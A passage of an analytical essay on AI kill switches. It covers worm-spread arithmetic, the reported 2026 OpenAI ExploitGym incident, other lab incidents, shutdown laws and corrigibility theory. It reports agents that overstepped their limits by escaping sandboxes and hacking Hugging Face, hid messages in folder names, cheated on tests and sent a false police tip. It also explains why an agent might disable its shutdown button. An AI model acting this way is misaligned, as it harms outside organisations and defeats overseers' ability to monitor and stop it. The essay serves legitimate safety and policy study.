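A little arithmetic shows what Papernot's "device by device" would demand. Suppose there are N copies of a worm. In each round, every copy makes r new ones, and defenders then remove a fraction p of the total. After one round the number left is

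N × (1 + r) × (1 − p).

The number of copies shrinks only when (1 + r)(1 − p) is below 1, which means p must be greater than r/(1 + r). If each copy makes one new copy per round, defenders have to remove more than half of all copies each round. If each makes four, they have to remove more than 80%. These values of r are invented to illustrate the formula.

If there are 100 copies at the start and r = 1, a team that removes 60% per round leaves 80 copies after one round, 64 after two and about 51 after three. A team that removes 40% leaves 120, then 144, then about 173. The total keeps growing even though the second team deletes more copies each round.

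The formula treats every copy as equally easy to find, which makes the defenders' task look easier than it is. A copy on a forgotten office computer may survive many rounds, so removing 99.9% of a worm's copies can be only a temporary success. With r = 4, one missed copy becomes 3,125 in five rounds if nobody removes any of its descendants.

In the trials by Guan and colleagues, one starting copy became about 21 in seven days, an average growth of around 55% a day. At that rate, defenders would have had to clean roughly 35% of the infected machines each day to stop the worm from spreading further, and more than that to shrink the outbreak. The share needed would have been higher in the early days, since the worm must have slowed as it ran out of machines to infect.

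Defenders can also make r smaller, which is often easier than finding every copy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses the same worm, notes that some ordinary measures still break its paths between machines. They include dividing a network into sealed sections, cancelling credentials, isolating infected machines and repairing known flaws. If such measures brought r down to zero, removing any fraction of the copies would reduce their number, and defenders could take their time. None of these measures is a kill switch in the ordinary sense, and each machine's owner has to apply them.

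### What happened at OpenAI

The best-documented case of AI agents spreading beyond their intended machines is the OpenAI incident disclosed in July 2026. The agents reached other organisations' computers and left working credentials and programs behind. Although the incident didn't involve a self-copying model, it gives some idea of what stopping a distributed system is like.

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. These include 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, also took part.

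The agents' sandboxes were on OpenAI's research cloud. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May with Artifactory, the internal service from which the agents installed software. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

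OpenAI had several chances to stop this early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They had a working switch that day but decided not to use it, advising that there was no need to stop the run.

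On 5 July, after the agents had disabled Artifactory by overloading it, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and were leaving each other messages in folder names.

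The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's staff had failed to notice the misbehaviour for weeks. The company's later account is worse in one respect, because some staff had noticed.

Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for answers on Hugging Face. One of them found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read in a public description of the test that the answer alone might not be enough. OpenAI's version of the test had no further check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

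Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual requests inside its network. The following day its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

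Stopping the agents took many separate steps. OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs, and in the first hours of 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages. Later that day, responders blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. By 23 July they had reported every workload using that family of models shut down and had locked away the weights. On 25 July they stopped all training and inference connected with the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July they shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed and which had been getting little traffic.

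That was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI ran the models itself and had every reason to act quickly. Most of the danger had presumably passed within the first day or two, but OpenAI still had to search its own systems for copies of the model, and its first search was incomplete.

Shutting down the main model wouldn't have been enough. One agent had installed a control program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Ending the tests would have stopped new commands from arriving, but only Hugging Face could remove the program. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test used leftover key material to create an administrator credential. Shutting down only the model that had left the key material there would not have stopped these agents.

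The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), describes how the same pattern could spread further if the software service were replaced with email, Slack and shared documents, and the sandboxed test runs with different people's personal agents. He calls the result "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". In Green's scenario, nobody could do what OpenAI did on 25 July, because the agents' owners would have nothing in common except that their agents read each other's messages.

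### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led to a series of others, which Ortutay (2026) lists in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* for the Associated Press. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta reported on 5 August that one of its models had got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company. Irregular, the contractor running that test, attributed this to the same kind of fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular.

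Other incidents involved government websites. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company took too long to disclose it. OpenAI found that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no sign of a break-in. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website and a Canadian government website. It said the agents in the American case appeared to come from OpenAI, but it wasn't confident about the Canadian case. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, though the police website marked the tip as spam.

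According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 unexpectedly attacked a real target during safety testing by the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. That's a good reason not to read too much into them. The Australian gym booking came from ordinary use but was much less serious.

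The delays matter more to the kill switch debate than the damage does. Google's model hacked the three companies in May, and the public heard about it in September. Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records. In both the Google and Anthropic incidents, the tests ran on systems that somebody could have shut down. A better switch would have made no difference because the people in charge didn't yet know there was anything to stop.

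### Could anyone shut down everything?

If a dangerous AI spread across the world, local switches might be too slow or too few. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread, or soon will spread, around the globe and threatens human wellbeing or the survival of the US government.

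One measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The data centres might still survive, since a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulse might also harm the people fighting the AI more than it harms the AI.

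Another option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. Attacking the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks the most practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Halting traffic routing would require controlling nearly all the large backbone networks, most of which are likely to be outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, although satellites and private links would remain.

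In the earlier formula, an internet shutdown would reduce r without increasing p. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also have to manage without it.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete it. Both are speculative, and people might lose control of them too, which would leave another self-copying program that nobody can recall.

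He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably once an AI has spread around the world, that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand, and that preventing such a case matters most. A separate RAND exercise suggests that the planning would have to cover how to identify the attacker. In *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who or what was behind it emerged as a key need. Officials are unlikely to reach the point of choosing a shutdown method if they can't tell a rogue AI from a foreign government's hackers.

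### The case for local measures

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing up networks, so his study doesn't assess kill switches in general. He wrote that these measures are probably critical parts of any overall strategy, and later told Hall that they could have been enough for the incidents so far.

The main reason to agree with him is that the chips the most capable models need are scarce and mostly sit in big data centres with known owners. Guan and colleagues accept that the leading models need too much computing power to be used in a self-contained worm. A closed model's weights also normally stay with its developer, so even an agent active on a thousand other people's computers stops when the developer, or a cloud company hosting the model, refuses its requests.

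The July incident supports Vermeer's argument about reach. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers while the models were running under OpenAI's control, and the two companies could end the incident together without cutting off a country or asking a government for help. The incident gives less support to his argument about speed, because the break-in at Hugging Face was over by 13 July and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

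The hardware argument will also get weaker as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, running on one chip, did as well as GPT-5.4 in the copying tests, and the worm needed only one chip to run its model. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If somebody ran an open model on rented machines, its developer could not stop it at the source. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B would probably still need data-centre chips, so a cloud provider could stop it if someone could tell the provider which customer to cut off.

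## Who could order a shutdown, and would they do it?

The US government has already forced two leading AI models offline without a law written for the purpose. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals, and within hours it had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

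The legal basis was plausible but open to doubt. American export rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and the department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But Anthropic's customers never received the models' weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers, and export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners using American software this way. Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. An essay for the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models and didn't mention individual answers.

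The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. He considered it serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow, had revealed only a few minor flaws, and would work on other models already in use. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, adds that officials presented their evidence verbally. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations, and never published what had triggered them or what had satisfied its concerns.

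Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A legal order then worked, which is a reason for the government to have some power of this kind. But nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether officials had used it well, which is a reason for Congress to set its limits in advance.

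### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and Moran announced their bill three weeks after the models became available again. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and it promised that the bill would provide clear authority and a clear process.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, to develop. It would impose duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would exempt companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting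 through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

A company within the definition would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement also lists throttling as a required ability, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider mandating it. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to disable one of a model's abilities and move customers to a backup system or an earlier version, and whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

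The power to order a shutdown depends on a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three kinds, which require no harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident "has occurred", the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.

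So officials could act before anyone died, but only after something had happened. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let the government act before a disaster, but only if the disaster was imminent and on a much larger scale.

A company that received an order under the House bill would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress. A company that objected would have to obey first, and would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

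Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year, as the largest developers probably do, would earn more each day than the maximum fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would presumably be a more serious threat to a company of that size.

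The bill does less to ensure that the switch would work. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency, provided the company repaired it in time. The bill also doesn't explicitly require companies to test the mechanism beforehand, and it requires audits only after an order. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September in a way that a test might have revealed.

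The bill was still waiting for a vote on 26 November, when *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the next Congress. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill.

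### What the bill would miss

The sponsors say their bill addresses the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the text may not cover it. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from every kind of covered incident, and *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) says that OpenAI's agent went rogue "during a security test". The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the drafters probably didn't have the attack in mind.

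The Secretary could argue that the incident counts anyway, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that a set of 898 hacking tasks qualifies. The agent that got online on 20 September was in training, which isn't obviously testing. If OpenAI's argument held and training didn't count as testing, the bill would cover that agent, which sent questions to an outside chatbot, but not the agents that broke into another company.

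The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke models into lying or dodging controls, and companies would test less if every success exposed them to a shutdown order. An exclusion that ended when a model acted on computers outside the test would still protect testers, while allowing a shutdown order for what happened in July.

Even with undisputed power to order a shutdown, officials would have been too late to stop the July break-in. It was over by 13 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. The bill would then have given the company until 4 August to report the incident. Hugging Face might have told officials sooner, but before ordering a shutdown they would have had to work out whose agents were responsible.

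The bill also may not cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI never meant to release the model that was most active in July. The duties fall only on companies that offer a system to others, so a company that kept all its models to itself would have none. OpenAI sells other models, so the bill would probably cover it, and its duty to be able to stop "a covered technology" could then extend to unreleased ones. Under the revenue test, a company whose first successful product came out in January would have no duties until the following year, however dangerous the product was.

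Free open-weight models mostly fall outside the bill. A developer that only publishes weights has no hosted service to stop and may earn nothing from the model. A company that hosts the model for paying customers could be covered, but only if it met the revenue threshold and the model had cost enough to develop. The small models in the worm and copying experiments probably cost far less than $100 million. The Secretary could widen the definitions, and the bill requires any update to consider how developers release weights. But no rule would let a developer recall copies. Maldonado argues that any checks on open-weight models should come before publication, and that foreign models may require sanctions instead.

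A shutdown order may also go to someone who can't carry it out. In the insurer's case, if a court or an official ordered the developer to stop the agent, the developer could refuse the agent's requests, but the insurer would still have to cancel the agent's passwords, and the bill places no duty on the insurer. The lockout imagined in the Washington Examiner op-ed would count as a covered incident because the system would be subverting a shutdown mechanism. The company could then receive an order to shut down a system it was already failing to shut down.

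Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals generally focus on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how anyone would do it. President Trump's assurance, reported by Axios, that we "always have something to stop them" also leaves out how it would be done.

### California and the European Union

California nearly required an off-switch two years earlier. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have made developers build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation (Local News Matters, *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models*, 2025). The next year's bill, SB 53, was milder. As amended, it would make developers disclose whether they could shut a model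 down but wouldn't require them to be able to, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly.

Newsom has since moved back towards a mandate. When he named four expert advisers in September 2026, the proposals under consideration included making companies develop an emergency shutoff, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). One of the four was Gillian Hadfield, who had written in 2023 about the institutions an off switch would need. The recommendations of 18 November went further and would give the state itself authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

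Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters report, says the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Requiring this demonstration is a clear improvement on the House bill. It also makes sense to let the company decide first, since its engineers know the system best, but a company could waste valuable time by stalling without refusing.

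None of the November recommendations is law yet. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

The European Union's AI Act already contains a more limited stop requirement. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. The person overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. That would help an employer whose screening software had begun rejecting every applicant, but it wasn't designed for an agent that has escaped from a developer's servers. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

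### Why the people in charge might hesitate

Vermeer objected in his interview with Hall that even where a switch exists, there are incentives not to use it. A rough calculation shows how much those incentives could matter.

Suppose an alarm has probability p of being real. If it is real, stopping the system avoids harm worth H. Stopping costs C whether the alarm is real or not, so it is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C/H. If H is $100 million and C is $5 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the alarm is more than 5% likely to be real.

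A company faces different numbers, partly because much of the harm may fall on strangers. Suppose it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, or $10 million, and that a shutdown would send $3 million of its business to competitors. That business is a loss to the company but not to the country, since the competitors gain it, and it brings the company's own cost of stopping to $8 million. The company would therefore wait until the alarm was more than 80% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show how a careful, well-informed company could reasonably, from its own point of view, keep a dangerous system running.

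Making the company pay for more of the harm would change its decision. If it expected to pay for half, it would stop at 16%. California is trying something like this with a lawsuit its attorney general filed in the same week as the November recommendations, which seeks to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A successful suit might do more to make companies use their switches than a law requiring companies to have them.

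OpenAI's behaviour fits the calculation fairly well. In June its staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite an alarm. After the break-in became public, the company twice paused training at its own expense. So De Backer was wrong to predict that nobody in AI would ever feel obliged to use the kill switch, but OpenAI was much more willing to stop once the danger was obvious.

The people deciding may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. Colgan and colleagues list this among the main ways a shutdown could fail, and warn that a capable AI system might cause the disagreement itself by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order it to stop. A plan agreed beforehand helps. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, uncertainty leads to a stop rather than more discussion. The slow stop in September shows why such a plan also needs rehearsal.

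Supporters of the House bill reply that a reliable switch is good for business. In a statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, argued that cars can go fast only because they have brakes. He expects developers with good controls to attract customers that their rivals can't. That is a good argument for having a switch, and the insurer would probably pay extra for one, but it is a weaker argument for using the switch on a paying customer. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, but that result doesn't establish when a company or an official should use it either.

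Outside verification, which Anthropic's Jack Clark asked for, could at least confirm that the mechanism works and that staff know the plan. The verifier would need some independence from the company. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". The November recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

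### What else stops working

Britain's government rejected a kill switch of its own in September, Hale reported, but an American one had already affected people in Britain in June. Members of the British parliament pointed out that Fable 5's users at the time of the shutdown included hospitals, companies and researchers, according to Maldonado. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, points out that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt cyber defenders. The same skill at finding software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a hospital repair them.

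Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it. Suddenly shutting down a model that had been handling claims, payrolls or appointments for a year would do much more damage. It would also be harder to order, because the official would have to weigh a possible attack against disruption that was certain to happen.

Backup systems are the best answer to this. The House bill's optional measures include moving customers to an earlier version of a model, which might keep a hospital's records searchable while engineers worked on the newer one. An earlier version would help less if it shared the newer one's fault, and in July OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models. A second supplier is safer but costs more. After the June shutdown, Maldonado expects prudent buyers to split their work between suppliers, and he considers the added expense a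 tax on productivity. It is probably worth paying for a hospital, but less so for a shop that could manage without its chatbot for a day.

Backups also make people more willing to stop a system. In the earlier calculation, if backups cut the basic cost of a shutdown from $5 million to $1 million, the company would stop when the alarm was 40% likely to be real instead of 80%. If the company also expected to pay for half the harm, it would stop at 8%, close to the 5% that was best for everyone before backups.

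Partial measures are another way to reduce the damage. Maldonado thinks that in June the government should have told Anthropic about the jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for repairing the safeguards, and taken stronger steps only if the repair failed. Maldonado cites the restricted return of Mythos 5, to about 100 vetted American institutions, as evidence that a narrower response was possible. This approach seems right for a flaw that nobody was yet exploiting, but an agent already inside hospital systems would need to be stopped before any discussion.

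Frequent shutdowns could also make the kill switch less effective. In June, foreign buyers learned that Washington could cut off an American model without warning. If they respond by choosing Chinese open-weight models, US officials will be able to stop fewer systems. Maldonado therefore proposes that before officials restrict a closed American model, they should have to show that open-weight and foreign models can't already do the same thing. That test is reasonable when the worry is about an ability, such as finding flaws in software, but it makes less sense when a system is misbehaving, because stopping an attack is useful even if another model could have carried it out.

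### Could officials abuse the power?

A company may be too slow to shut down its own model because it would lose revenue. An official who doesn't bear that loss may act too quickly, and may also have a grudge against the company. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but the suspicion was hard to answer because there was no published standard for such orders.

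Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have a similar power. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei argued that it should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. The order involved no published outside assessment. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* discusses who gets to order a shutdown and on what evidence, and concludes that this one did not improve safety.

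War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* instead argues from the same events that, without a proper institution, a company's untested claims about its own model can decide what happens to the public. It calls for a body that is better insulated from corporate and political pressure and applies the same process to every developer whose models raise comparable security questions.

The House bill does a reasonable job of filling two of the gaps that Frazier and Lisa Klaassen found in kill switch proposals, because it says who would act and what they would shut off. But it is very loose about when a shutdown is justified. A "loss-of-control scenario" has no minimum level of harm, so the AI assistant that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list might qualify if it ran on a large enough model. Millions of people use AI systems constantly, so a hostile Secretary could probably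 find a covered incident at any big developer in any week.

The bill does have some protections. The Secretary must act proportionately and consult two other officials, Congress receives a report, and a court can review the order. A company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, who can reject it by not replying. A company that had lost a model over a gym booking would very likely win in court. But the bill sets no deadline for the judges, so the ruling might take weeks or months, and the model would stay off in the meantime.

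The bill also sets no end date for an order and doesn't say what a company must do to get one lifted, which was one of Maldonado's main complaints about June. Maldonado wants written notice and a chance to respond before a shutdown, but in a real emergency that would give a rogue system more time to run. An order could instead take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it. That would avoid the delay and require officials to put their evidence in writing within the week.

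## Why might an AI agent resist being switched off?

A shutdown can fail because nobody notices the problem, because the people in charge are reluctant to act, or because the AI agent interferes. In theory, an agent that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal might interfere because being switched off could stop it from achieving that goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument doesn't assume that the agent fears death or dislikes people.

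The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, with each value multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose such an agent gets a utility of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping early, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button before it finishes. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Disabling the button takes time and effort, which lowers its utility by 0.05, but guarantees that it finishes. Its utility is then 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it disables the button.

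The agent does better by disabling the button whenever the penalty for doing so is less than 0.30. This holds whether the agent is curing a disease or clearing an insurer's duplicate files, because 0.95 is greater than 0.70 in both cases. Researchers call staying in operation an "instrumentally convergent" goal, meaning one that helps with many different final goals.

This agent is very simple, though. It assigns no value to being stopped at the right moment, and it learns nothing from someone's wish to stop it. Much of the later argument is about whether capable agents would share these limitations.

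### What a cooperative agent would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though it has an incentive not to. Such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it changes, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible too. Researchers still start from this account, and Nayebi (2026) restates its requirements before building on them.

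An obvious way to get cooperation is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such a reward can fail by being too small or too large. If the reward is x, leaving the button alone in the example now scores 0.70 + 0.3x, while disabling it still scores 0.95, so the agent disables the button if x is below about 0.83. If the agent could also give up 0.05 of its score to make sure somebody pressed the button, doing so would score x − 0.05, which is the best option if x is above about 1.07. The agent leaves the button alone only when x lies between those two values.

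The range narrows as the penalty for interference shrinks. If the penalty for either kind is 0.01, x has to lie between about 0.97 and 1.01. The right value also depends on the agent's prospects. If the task turned out to be worth 2, a reward of 1 for shutting down would be too small, and the agent would disable the button.

An agent given too large a reward for being shut down would stop itself at the first opportunity. If it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might do damage on purpose so that its programmers would press it.

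Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still gain by keeping people away from the button, so it would have a reason to search for methods the penalties didn't cover. The researchers compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to interfere with the button, but reported that they didn't know how to build one.

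Programmers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. Shutdown becomes difficult only when an agent can work out that the button exists and interfere with it.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

The button example uses one goal, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how an agent would behave across all the goals it might have. They modelled its world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. In this model, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave.

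The proof works by reshuffling the rewards. If an agent must eventually settle in one of three states ("off", room A or room B), there are six ways to assign them rewards of 1, 2 and 3. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of these, so an optimal agent stays on in the other four. With 1,000 states to settle in, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. If the rewards in any reward function are reshuffled among the possible outcomes, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour settling in a state other than "off" as favour "off". This is what "tend to" means in the title of their paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so an agent that stays on to keep its options open is seeking power in their sense. In their Pac-Man example,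 the game ends when a ghost catches the player. For most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score, an optimal player avoids immediate death because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. The options it keeps by staying on must include a relabeled copy of those it would have after shutting down. The most widely applicable version also assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues pointed out that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjectured that the main conclusions would carry over to more realistic agents.

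The theorem also counts every reshuffle of the rewards equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this objection with a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone who would help an old lady across the road might value that at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the helper had an even chance of becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the helper's options doesn't make robbery more likely.

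In Thorstad's second example, an agent can enter Dreamland, a network of harmless states where it would do nothing but count sheep and could never leave. If the network were big enough, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a capable agent would see that the states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what such an agent will do.

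The two examples are strong reasons not to use the theorem to predict how trained models will behave. Still, an optimal agent accepts shutdown only if its rewards make shutdown worthwhile, and someone has to set the rewards up that way.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines what follows from a single agent's preferences, rather than counting goals. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. "Preferences" is shorthand here, since the agent only has to act as if it had them.

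Thornley's agent faces three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These options change only the probability of a press. The opening theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts it would do next.
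- It is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button.
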